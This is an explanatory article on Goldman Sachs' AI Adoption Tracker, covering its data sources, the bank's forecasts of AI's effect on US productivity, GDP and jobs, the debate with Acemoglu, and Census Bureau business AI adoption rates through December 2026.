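# The Goldman Sachs AI Adoption Tracker and the bank's forecasts of when AI will lift productivity and GDP

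## What is the AI Adoption Tracker, and how is it put together?

The AI Adoption Tracker is a recurring report by economists at the US investment bank Goldman Sachs. It tracks how much companies invest in artificial intelligence, how many American firms use it, and how it affects jobs and productivity. The report comes from Goldman Sachs Research, which writes economic and market analysis for the bank's clients, chiefly investors. The team works under Jan Hatzius, chief economist and head of Global Investment Research (Goldman Sachs, *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI*, 2026). Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the global economics team, wrote the first editions with the economist Devesh Kodnani. By March 2025 Briggs was writing about AI and the labor market with another economist, Sarah Dong (Fortune, 2025), and Dong and Briggs wrote the edition of 1 December 2026.

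The tracker follows up a 2023 forecast by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would raise productivity and begin to lift US growth measurably in 2027. They expected investment in hardware to come first, then regular use at work, and only then a rise in productivity. The tracker has a set of measures for each of these stages. In an interview that Goldman Sachs published in 2024, Briggs said that AI would have no large effect on productivity until many more firms used it in their regular work.

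Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Potential growth is the rate at which an economy can grow over time, and it roughly equals the growth of labor productivity plus the growth of the labor force. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year and the labor force by 0.5%, the economy can grow by about 2.0% a year. If AI raises productivity growth to 1.9% and the labor force grows as before, potential growth rises to about 2.4%. After ten years, the extra 0.4 percentage points a year would make the economy about 4% larger than it would otherwise have been.

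### Launch and frequency

In the tracker's edition of 2 July 2024, Goldman's economists wrote that they had launched it "earlier this year" in a report on the state of the AI transition. That is evidently the report of 2 April 2024, which Ge (2024), in *Goldman Sachs*, described at length for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The April report already had most of the later components: investment forecasts, earnings calls, Census figures, labor market data and a collection of productivity studies. Much of what goes into the tracker began in 2023. Goldman's forecasts date from that year, the Census Bureau started asking businesses about AI that September, and the tracker's layoff count goes back to that May.

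Goldman first published the tracker quarterly, then moved to roughly monthly editions at some point between July 2025 and March 2026. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs*, a news article on the December 2024 edition, gives the change since the third quarter, and *How much is AI really replacing jobs?* (Lichtenberg, 2025) compares second-quarter figures with those of the first. By March 2026 the comparison was with the previous month, according to *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the edition of 29 May 2026 put adoption at 19.5%, down 0.3 percentage points from "the last tracker". The previous figure must therefore have been 19.8%. Since the March figure was below 19%, at least one other edition came out between March and 29 May. The December 2025 edition fits either a quarterly or a monthly schedule.

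### Investment

The economists track investment with two kinds of data. The first is stock analysts' revenue forecasts for companies that sell chips, servers and cloud computing, and how much those forecasts have risen since the boom began. In 2024 Briggs put the increase for AI hardware suppliers at about $250 billion over a year. The second is the national accounts, the official statistics from which the US government calculates GDP.

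Analysts' forecasts are available early, but they are only expectations, and they cover worldwide sales, including chips that never reach an American data center. The national accounts record what firms in the United States actually spent, but they arrive later and do not cleanly separate AI equipment from other computing equipment. Ge recounts that in April 2024 Goldman's economists saw an AI investment cycle starting to show in share prices and revenue forecasts, but no significant rise in the national accounts. The rise has since become clear there too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported from the December 2026 edition that AI hardware investment in the accounts was $697 billion above its 2022 level. That figure overstates the direct addition to GDP, which excludes the value of imported equipment. It is also impossible to tell from spending on servers how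 many firms use AI.

### The Census survey behind the adoption rate

The tracker's headline figure, the adoption rate, is the share of US businesses that currently use AI. It comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) explain the survey's design in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. Once a year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses from its register and divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets a questionnaire every 12 weeks. The sample covers private employers outside farming, so it leaves out self-employed people with no staff.

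About 16% of the businesses replied in the first months of the AI questions. Bonney and colleagues had about 164,500 businesses in their main sample, which is very large for a business survey. The Bureau weights the answers to make them representative by state, sector and size. But if firms interested in AI are more likely to respond than similar firms that are not, the weighted adoption rate will still be too high.

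The Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Both questions originally covered only the production of goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau widened them to any business function, so later readings are not comparable with earlier ones. It asks every business the second question, including those already using AI, so the six-month figure includes current users who expect to continue. Press accounts can get this wrong. In his article on the December 2026 edition, Lichtenberg wrote that 25.0% of establishments used AI and "another 28.2%" expected to within six months. The expected increase was 3.2 percentage points, the difference between the two figures.

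"Establishments" is also a loose term here. Statisticians use it for single workplaces, but the Bureau sends its questionnaire to companies because large companies said they would not supply contacts for each site. As a result, a company that operates in several sectors counts in the national total and the totals by firm size, but not in any sector's total.

The person who fills in the survey partly decides what counts as AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* defines AI to include machine learning, voice recognition and text analytics, much of which is older than generative AI. Briggs nonetheless described the roughly 5% of companies counted in 2024 as using generative AI. Other features of the survey lower the figure. When the Bureau tested the questions, respondents' most common difficulty was deciding what qualified as AI, and some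 worked in accounting and did not know their company's technical plans. A firm may also not realize that software it buys uses AI, or may use AI so incidentally that nobody thinks to report it.

Briggs has defended the original, narrow question. On Goldman Sachs' podcast *AI Exchanges* (2025), he acknowledged that its result was lower than headline adoption rates, but argued that raising productivity requires regular use in production. That is a good reason to prefer the narrow question for testing a growth forecast. The figure from the question as widened in November 2025 is less suited to that test because it includes uses further from production.

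### Businesses and workers

The adoption rate gives a bakery with four employees the same weight as a bank with 40,000. If nine businesses had 10 employees each, a tenth had 910, and only the tenth used AI, the adoption rate would be 10%, but 91% of the workers would have an employer that uses AI. The actual gap between the two measures is much narrower, because many small firms use AI and many large ones did not when the survey began. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, Bonney and colleagues found that 18.1% of firms used AI in early 2024 and that those firms employed 22.3% of the sector's workers.

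Neither share measures how many people use AI. An employer may answer yes when one department has a chatbot, and staff may use ChatGPT at firms that answer no. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which is unrelated to Goldman's, surveys individuals, and 40.5% of employed respondents had used generative AI for work as of August 2026. An internal Goldman survey, which asked 100 of the bank's investment bankers about their clients, put the share of companies using AI at 37%, against about 10% in the Census data, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025). Companies that hire Goldman's bankers are mostly large, so both figures can be right.

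### Earnings calls, job postings and layoffs

Goldman's economists count how many listed companies mention AI on their quarterly earnings calls with investors and analysts. Recent editions give the share of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large US-listed companies, that mention AI and labor together. The count reflects what managers want to talk about or what analysts ask them. It leaves out unlisted companies, which are the great majority of American businesses, and a mention may refer to hiring, to cuts or to a plan that never happens. Companies can also talk about AI long before it produces results. Fortune (2026) reported on a separate note by Ronnie Walker, a senior US economist at Goldman, who found that AI dominated discussion of fourth-quarter earnings but that there was still no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy as a whole.

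Job postings that mention AI skills indicate demand for workers. In the podcast, Briggs said they had risen by 25% to 50% relative to other postings, and Lichtenberg put them at 24% of information technology openings but only 1.5% of all openings in mid-2025. Neither said who supplied the data. Postings can show firms preparing to build AI tools before any productivity gain appears, but not every posting leads to a hire, and postings don't capture firms that train their existing staff instead.

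For the layoff count, Goldman's economists add up announced job cuts for which the company itself names AI as a reason. As Lichtenberg points out, this misses hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. The count can also be too high, because it includes cuts that companies attribute to AI even if no software has replaced anyone. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has remarked that the money for the lost jobs goes to AI whether or not AI takes over the work. His firm keeps its own tally of layoff announcements, and its figure for October 2026 was close to Goldman's. That offers some reassurance that the announcements were added up correctly, but it does not show whether the companies' stated reasons are true.

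### Exposed occupations

Since layoff announcements miss so much, the economists also look for AI's effects in official labor statistics. In 2023 they scored how exposed different kinds of work were to automation by AI. They use the scores to check whether more exposed parts of the labor market do worse on job growth, unemployment, job-finding rates, layoff rates, hours or earnings. This method can detect slow hiring that no company announces. Briggs and Dong found that the scores matched actual adoption well.

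It is hard to separate AI's effect on those jobs from everything else that affects them. In July 2025 Briggs thought that recent graduates' troubles were due in large part to low hiring and firing throughout the labor market, and that people often overstated AI's role. An effect confined to a few occupations, such as call-center work, can also be too small to see in an economy-wide average. The December 2026 edition goes beyond exposure scores and compares measured adoption with payrolls and unemployment across industries. It also estimates the number of construction jobs tied to data centers, based on the excess over the general trend in construction rather than a headcount.

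### Productivity studies

The last component is a collection of outside findings on how much more workers produce with generative AI. The economists separate academic studies from gains that firms report themselves, which they call company anecdotes. In April 2024 the academic results ranged from 9% to 56%, with a median of 16% and an average of 25%, pulled up by a few large results. Press accounts of later editions have mostly quoted the average.

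According to Ge, Goldman's economists point out the weaknesses themselves. The numbers would be too high because early adopters tend to be the firms with the most to gain, and because researchers and companies publish successes more readily than failures. They would be too low because the early studies covered only some of the tasks that AI might eventually take on. The March 2026 edition also used figures on the time business customers save from OpenAI, which sells them the product.

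Even an unbiased study of this type measures only particular tasks. A worker who gets 25% more done per hour on tasks that fill a tenth of the day saves 2% of the day. The gain for the whole economy depends on how many people use AI and for how much of their work. The studies can therefore find an average gain of 25% while the adoption rate is in single digits and national productivity shows no visible change.

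### What the public can see

Goldman sends the full reports to clients. Everyone else relies on the bank's summaries and podcasts, whose accuracy it says it does not guarantee, and on journalists who have seen an edition and choose what to report. Much of the public detail on the 2026 editions comes from one journalist, Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune. His article on the May 2026 edition opens with job losses and mentions only near the end that the adoption rate had slipped. Fortune used generative AI to help draft the July 2025 article, which an editor checked, and Ge's account of the founding report appears to be a translation from Chinese. Small differences in wording between such accounts therefore deserve little weight.

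The bank also has a stake in the subject. The slides for *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023) carried Goldman's standard notice that it does business with companies its research covers and may have a conflict of interest. In October 2026 its chief executive, David Solomon, was telling small businesses about a $500 million AI push with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *Goldman Sachs CEO David Solomon on AI's economic impact* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Through 2025 the bank's economists kept reporting low adoption and little effect on the labor market, even though such interests might encourage optimism. Bias could most easily enter the parts that rest on the economists' judgment, such as which studies to collect or how to score an occupation, and outsiders cannot easily rebuild those. They can more easily check the adoption rate, because the Census Bureau publishes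 the survey results itself.

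## When did Goldman Sachs expect AI to lift growth, and what has it revised?

In March 2023, Goldman's economists estimated how much generative AI could add to productivity if firms adopted it widely. They gave no date for the gain and left it out of the bank's regular growth forecasts because they thought it too uncertain. In October 2023, they added a much smaller gain to those forecasts, starting in 2027.

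### The March 2023 estimate

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues started from individual work tasks, using O*NET, an American database that describes what people do in more than 900 occupations. It sorts work into 39 kinds of activity, and the economists judged that AI could take over work in 13 of them, such as processing information and scheduling. O*NET also grades difficulty on a seven-point scale, and they assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4. Analyzing what medical care costs across all US hospitals is a 6, so they assumed AI could not do it. They also excluded occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work.

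By this count, AI could automate about 25% of work tasks in the United States. The share was 46% in office and administrative jobs, 44% in legal jobs and only 6% in construction. It was about the same in the euro area as in the United States, and 18% worldwide. The often-quoted figure of 300 million jobs comes from the worldwide share. It adds up fractions of jobs into full-time equivalents, so it measures how much work AI might do and is not a forecast of layoffs.

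The economists next estimated how much labor this would save. They assumed that employers would probably replace workers if AI could do at least half of their job, which was the case for 7% of US employment. For another 63% of workers, AI could do between 10% and 49% of the job, leaving them time for other things. The remaining 30% would see little change. The 50% threshold was illustrative, but the economists used the resulting 7% directly in their growth estimate.

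They then added up three effects on productivity: the labor that firms save, the extra output of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers once they find new jobs. They assumed that most displaced workers would find jobs only slightly less productive than their old ones. To estimate the second effect, they relied on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where output per worker typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. All those studies predate ChatGPT, and the economists acknowledged that extrapolating from them was hard.

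The total boost was about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which would double the recent pace of US productivity growth. The boost fell to 0.3 points a year if AI could manage only tasks of difficulty 2, and rose to 2.9 at difficulty 6. Spreading adoption over 20 years instead of ten halved the annual figure.

### The 15% and 7% figures

Goldman's economists put the total gain in US productivity and GDP at 15% once adoption is complete, before any deductions. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years compounds to about 16%. The difference is probably rounding, because Hatzius and colleagues put the boost at "just under" 1.5 points in their summary, and 1.4 points a year compounds to 14.9%.

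The 7% is a separate estimate for the whole world. In March 2023 the economists wrote that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. They also estimated that AI would add 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the countries they cover. Over a decade that would come to about 15%, roughly twice the 7% figure, and they did not explain the difference. They expected emerging economies to benefit later, which would lower the world's gain within any single decade. In October, Goldman Sachs put the possible long-run gain in world GDP at "as much as 15%", provided that displaced workers find new jobs and there is enough capital to support the extra output. MIT Sloan later cited the 7% as Goldman's prediction, although the economists had kept it out of their forecasts.

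### The dated forecast of October 2023

Anstey reported for Bloomberg that, under the new forecasts, AI would add 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, bringing growth to 2.0% and 2.3%. Without AI, growth would be 1.9% in both years, so AI accounts for the whole increase between them. In the euro area, AI would first lift growth in 2028, by 0.1 points, and the boost would reach 0.3 points by 2034. It would reach 0.3 points in Japan by 2033 and 0.2 points in China by 2034.

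Briggs and Kodnani gave two reasons for going so far below 1.5 points. First, they wanted to avoid double counting. Investment in information technology had been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years, so a forecast that extends past trends already includes a good deal of new technology. Some AI spending also replaces spending on other technology that would have raised productivity. Second, productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop, so part of AI's contribution only offsets that slowdown. If productivity growth would have slipped from 1.5% to 1.2% without AI, a boost of 0.7 points would lift it to 1.9%, only 0.4 points above where it started.

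Adoption would also be far from complete by 2034. In *Gen AI*, an issue of Goldman's *Top of Mind* series edited by Nathan and Grimberg (2024), Briggs explained that the 0.4 points corresponded to a 6.1% gain in US GDP by 2034 before the deductions, or about 40% of the eventual 15%. If the boost rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4 points, the published forecast adds only about 2% to GDP over the same years, so the deductions remove about two thirds of the effect.

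Goldman described the 2027 effect as measurable, but 0.1 percentage points is smaller than many routine revisions to GDP growth. Reported growth of 1.8% or 2.0% in 2027 therefore could not show whether the forecast was right.

### Why adoption by half of businesses matters

Goldman's economists based their argument about timing on the electric motor, which dates from about 1890, and the personal computer, which they date to 1981. Hatzius and colleagues found that in both cases productivity growth took off about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it. Productivity then grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for a decade, the same boost they estimated for AI.

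Two cases are weak support for a rule, and a twenty-year lag from the release of ChatGPT would give a start date of 2042, not 2027. Goldman's economists expected AI to spread faster, partly because people can use it in ordinary language, and they thought broad adoption would accelerate in the second half of the 2020s. The 2027 start date is a judgment based on evidence like this, including surveys in which executives expected little effect within three years and a much larger one in three to ten.

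It is also unclear which businesses the one-half threshold covers. The March report refers to half of US businesses, while Goldman Sachs later referred to half of "affected businesses". If many small firms have little use for AI, half of affected businesses could be well under half of all businesses. The Census adoption rate, about a quarter in December 2026, covers both affected and unaffected firms, so it cannot show exactly how close adoption is to the threshold.

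### What changed and what did not

| Forecast | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| First effect on US growth | 2027 (October 2023) | No known change |
| US growth, late 2020s | 2.0% in 2027 (October 2023) | 2.1% average for 2025–2029 (October 2025) |
| US growth, early 2030s | 2.3% by 2034 (October 2023) | 2.3% (October 2025) |
| US productivity gain after full adoption | 15% (June 2024) | 15% (October 2026) |
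| US workers displaced | 6–7% (August 2025) | About 9% (June 2026) |

In spring 2024 Goldman Sachs asked Briggs whether a year of data had changed the forecast. He said it had not, because the forecast included no boost from AI before 2027 and he thought the very small rise in adoption was in line with it. Weak productivity figures in 2024 were therefore consistent with the forecast, and only a failure of adoption to pick up in time would count against it.

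In the next update, *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis estimated that the economy's overall potential growth would average 2.1% a year in 2025–2029 and 2.3% in the early 2030s. These estimates are close to the 2023 figures of 2.0% for 2027 and 2.3% for 2034, though the comparison is loose because the 2023 figures are for single years and the 2025 figures are averages over several.

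Similar growth forecasts can also rest on different assumptions about AI. Abecasis expected productivity to grow by 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, with AI driving the acceleration. He expected labor force growth to add only about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.8 since 2019, because of tighter immigration policy. A larger AI effect would offset slower labor force growth in the total, so the 2.3% doesn't show that Goldman's view of AI stayed the same. Abecasis also thought that AI was already behind part of the technology industry's recent productivity growth, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of no boost before 2027. He listed faster adoption and human-level AI as the main upside risks, and disappointing AI investment among the downside risks.

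In 2026, Goldman does not appear to have changed its estimate of when AI will start to lift productivity or by how much. In March, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) still put the number of jobs exposed to AI worldwide at 300 million and used a ten-year horizon. Briggs repeated the 15% estimate in June and October. The bank's 2027 outlook, published in November, forecast global growth of 2.8%, up from 2.7% in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027* (2026). That forecast covers the whole economy for one year and is not a new estimate of AI's effect.

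### From 11 million displaced workers to 15 million

Goldman Sachs did revise its estimate of the share of workers who would lose their jobs to AI. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Briggs and Dong put it at 6–7% of the US workforce, within a range of 3% to 14%. They were still using that figure in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted them as expecting unemployment to peak about 0.6 points higher, or a million more people out of work. By June the estimate had risen to about 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years. Briggs gave both numbers on the Goldman Sachs podcast that month, and newspapers were repeating them in July. On the same base, the earlier 6–7% would be 10 to 12 million workers.

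Briggs had changed what he was counting, without becoming more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity or more pessimistic about its effect on jobs. His earlier method counted the "stock" of unemployed people, and the new one counted the "flow" of people out of their jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Someone who loses a job in March and starts another in May is part of the flow but is not counted among the unemployed in June.

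Both measures are based on what happened after earlier technologies raised productivity. According to *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝，高盛：1500万美国工人或将经历岗位转移*, 卜's Wallstreetcn account of the June report, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology increased unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 points over two years. Multiplying the job destruction ratio by 15 gives 7.5% to 9%. The published figure is at the top of that range, and in October Briggs wrote "up to 9%". The unemployment ratio gives 4.5% to 6%, slightly below the old estimate, so something else in the calculation must have changed.

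Briggs expects new jobs to eventually absorb the workers displaced by AI, a part of the forecast missing from the PYMNTS headline that AI will "eliminate" 15 million jobs. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million is 1.5 million a year, or about 0.9% of the workforce. Even if each displaced worker spent a full year out of work, unemployment would rise by less than a percentage point, which matches Briggs's estimate. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so a 5% rise in job creation would offset the losses.

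That reassurance depends on the losses being spread out, and Briggs's October 2026 note gives reasons to doubt this. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in past expansions and dropped in recessions. Briggs looked at 25 occupations that technology had disrupted and found that for each percentage point rise in national unemployment, their employment fell by an extra 4% over five years. On average, these occupations lost about 25% of their jobs in five years, according to 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*. They were the worst cases, such as photo processors and telephone operators, so they are a poor guide to the average worker. But if even a third of the 15 million lost their jobs in one recession year, that would be 5 million people, or about 3% of the workforce.

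### Acemoglu's objection

In the June 2024 issue of *Top of Mind*, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that AI would raise US GDP by about 0.9% over ten years, compared with Goldman's estimate of 6.1%.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates AI's effect on total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. He told Nathan and Grimberg how he got his numbers. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, but only 23% of those will be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggest that AI saves 27% of labor costs on a task. Multiplying the two gives about 1.2%, which he reduces to no more than 0.66% because labor is only part of the cost of production. He then lowers this to 0.53%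 because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. He estimates a larger gain in GDP, 0.9%, because firms also invest.

Goldman's matching figure for total factor productivity is 9.2%. Briggs, who replied in the same issue, broke down the gap of 8.7 percentage points:

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Briggs | Part of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 25% | 0.3 |
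| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% within ten years | All, after full adoption | 4.3 |
| Cost savings and extra output per worker | 27% savings, from two studies | Higher savings (36% with all the studies), plus more output | 1.7 |
| New tasks and workers moving to new jobs | Left out | Included | 2.4 |

About half of the gap comes from disagreement over whether automation will pay, and much of that disagreement reflects different time horizons. Acemoglu's 4.6% is for the next ten years, while Briggs's 25% has no deadline. The 9.2% is derived from the 15% that follows full adoption, so comparing it with a ten-year estimate exaggerates the disagreement. The GDP figures of 6.1% and 0.9% are more comparable, but still differ by a factor of almost seven. Acemoglu said the dispute was more about timing than about the technology's eventual potential. Briggs conceded that automating many exposed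 tasks might not pay even within ten years. But he expected costs to fall, as they usually do with new technology, and thought an AI application would cost little to roll out once built.

Acemoglu's 23% is questionable because it comes from a study of computer vision. A system that inspects parts in a factory may need cameras and training for that one site, whereas thousands of firms can use the same language model. His estimate of cost savings excludes an experiment in which programmers saved 56%, because the task was unusually simple. Excluding it seems reasonable and in any case explains little of the gap.

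The long historical record supports Briggs on new tasks, since some 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu replied that new work is "not a law of nature". Goldman's own March 2023 report partly supports him, since it cites research he co-wrote showing that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. In June 2026 Acemoglu, who forecasts less growth from AI than Briggs does, told the Goldman Sachs podcast that he expected a net loss of jobs within five years, though of less than 2% to 4%. Briggs expects no permanent loss.

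Goldman's June 2026 report found that AI coding agents had become cheaper than human developers, while other kinds of work still faced more constraints. Acemoglu also treats coding as an exception, because software engineers know how to instruct the models and check the results. He doubts that most large employers will follow until they can buy reliable, easy-to-use applications.

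## How many firms use AI, and is that more or less than expected?

By December 2026 a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to the tracker, compared with about 5% in spring 2024. About a third of that increase came from a new survey question the Census Bureau introduced in November 2025. Under the new question, the adoption rate rose from 17.4% to 25.0% in a year, and in the second half of 2026 it rose faster than businesses had expected. Goldman's economists do not appear to have published a forecast of the adoption rate, so the available comparison is with the expectations businesses report in the Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS).

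### The adoption rate by edition

Press accounts of the tracker report the adoption rate more often than the share of firms that expect to use AI in the next six months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a healthcare consultant's compilation of Census data, lists every reading since November 2025 and fills the gap between July and September 2026.

| Edition | Adoption rate | Six-month expectation |
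|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 5% | 6.6% (Census, February) |
| Third quarter 2024 | 5.9% | Not known |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6.1% | About 9% (Census, start of 2025) |
| First quarter 2025 | 7.4% | Not known |
| Second quarter 2025 | 9.2% | Not known |
| 8 September 2025 | 9.7% | Not known |
| *Break: wider question from November 2025. Earlier and later rates are not comparable.* | | |
| 8 December 2025 | 17.4% | About 21% (Census, end of 2025) |
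| March 2026 | Just under 19% | 22.3% |
| Edition before 29 May 2026 | 19.8% | Not known |
| 29 May 2026 | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| About 30 June 2026 | 20.6% | About 24% |
| July 2026 (Census only) | 21.8% | Not known |
| August 2026 (Census only) | 23.2% | Not known |
| September 2026 (Census only) | 23.8% | Not known |
| Edition before 1 December 2026 | 24.6% | Not known |
| *"Super Intelligence" wording from 19 October 2026* | | |
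| 1 December 2026 | 25.0% | 28.2% |

The 24.6% follows from the change that Lichtenberg reported for the December edition.

Small changes between editions mean little. The Census adoption rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% within two weeks in early 2026 and was back at 18.9% a month later. It also dipped to 19.5% in the May edition, then rose to 20.6% in the next survey. Over longer periods adoption has clearly risen, by 2.2 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and the start of May 2026 and by 5.5 points in the following six months.

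### The reworded question of November 2025

The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since 17 November 2025 it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives both versions, which are otherwise the same.

A bakery that writes its job advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The first question was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

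Adoption measured with the old question had reached about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A federal government shutdown then stopped the survey for six weeks, and the first result under the new question was 17.3%. Adoption had been growing by half a point to two points a quarter that year, so real growth during the gap could explain at most about one point of the jump. The change in wording explains the rest.

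The differences between industries fit this explanation. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared five large industries before and after the change. The rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. A factory may use AI in its office long before using it on the production line, whereas office work is what a consultancy sells.

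Some press coverage mistook the new figure for growth in adoption. Wallstreetcn's *The surge in AI adoption among American companies?* (2025) reported the 17.4% as part of an "adoption wave" without mentioning the new question.

### Did later survey changes cause the rise in 2026?

The Bureau changed the survey twice more in the second half of 2026, but neither change explains much of the increase.

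The Census Bureau replaces the whole sample of businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every year. It last used the old sample on 26 July 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Adoption was 21.5% in the final survey of the old sample and 21.8% in the first survey of the new one, an ordinary two-week change. By then the rate had risen two points since the start of May. The replacement may have added a little, because a fresh sample brings in newer companies and Allen notes that young firms tend to be active users of AI.

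The second change was to the name of the technology. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses in the BTOS whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It also gave new examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding, which might remind some respondents of software they had forgotten.

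Adoption was 24.6% in the last survey before this change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Almost all of the year's rise therefore came before the change. But the 0.4-point increase in the December edition is weak evidence of growth, because one figure comes from before the change and the other from after it.

The share of businesses answering "do not know" also rose, from 10–11% at the end of 2025 to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new term caused the rise. The Bureau counts these businesses in the total, so if some of them use AI, the true rate is higher than the published one.

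### How accurate were businesses' own expectations?

| When the Bureau asked | Expected in six months | Measured | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | About 5.9% | −0.7 |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% | About 0 |
| End of 2025 | About 21% | About 21% | About 0 |
| March 2026 | 22.3% | 23.8% | +1.5 |
| May 2026 | 22.7% | 25.0% | +2.3 |

In 2024 businesses were too optimistic about how soon they would use AI. Allen found that their next forecast was about right, with adoption at the end of June 2025 in line with what they had expected at the start of the year. At the end of 2025 the expected rate was about 21%, according to the chart data the Federal Reserve published with Allen's note, and the three Census readings for June 2026 average 21%.

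Businesses then underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In May 2026 they expected adoption to rise by 3.2 percentage points in six months, but it rose by 5.5. The March and May forecasts should count as one surprise, because the same summer acceleration pushed adoption above both. The June forecast of about 24% by December also looks likely to be too low, since the rate had already reached 25.0% at the start of November.

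The Bureau gets these figures by adding up what each business expects for itself, so they are not forecasts in the strict sense. A business that answers "do not know" adds nothing to the total, even if it starts using AI a month later. The Bureau also changed its sample between May and November, so the businesses that gave their expectations in May were not the ones surveyed in November.

Businesses' expectations have given an early signal of the direction of AI use. EIG, a Washington research group, noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024 while actual use stayed on its earlier trend. Actual use began to rise faster about six months later. The latest expectation is that 28.2% of businesses will be using AI around the end of May 2027, a rise of 3.2 points. Businesses expected the same increase in May 2026.

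### Which businesses use AI

AI use varies widely by industry. In spring 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, but only about 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau. Accommodation and food services had the lowest rate of the industries Allen lists, 8% at the end of 2025. The tracker also covers narrower industries, and in its December 2026 edition, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms used AI.

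AI use can vary widely within a broad sector. Health care and social assistance was slightly above the national rate for most of 2026, but Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

The businesses that expect the most growth in AI use have changed between editions of the tracker. In December 2025 they were telecommunications and financial companies, and in March 2026 they were broadcasters. By May, according to Lichtenberg, they were makers of chemicals and electrical equipment, and their growth would spread AI further into industries where few businesses had used it.

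Large businesses use AI much more than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. In each group below 50 employees, the rate was between 21% and 24%. Businesses with one to four employees used it slightly more than those with five to 19, perhaps partly because many of the smallest businesses are young.

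Those small businesses largely determine the headline figure. By Allen's count, 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Only 0.9% have at least 250, but those firms employ 56% of workers. If every large company began using AI tomorrow, the adoption rate would barely move, even though more than half of the workforce would then have an employer that uses it.

According to the December 2026 edition, more than half of the largest businesses expect to be using AI by mid-2027, while growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. A year earlier, 40% of large businesses expected to be using it within six months. Their actual use was 37% in spring 2026 and passed 40% by the autumn. That was roughly on schedule or a little late, so the largest companies were not the main source of the surprise in 2026.

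### The scare over large firms in 2025

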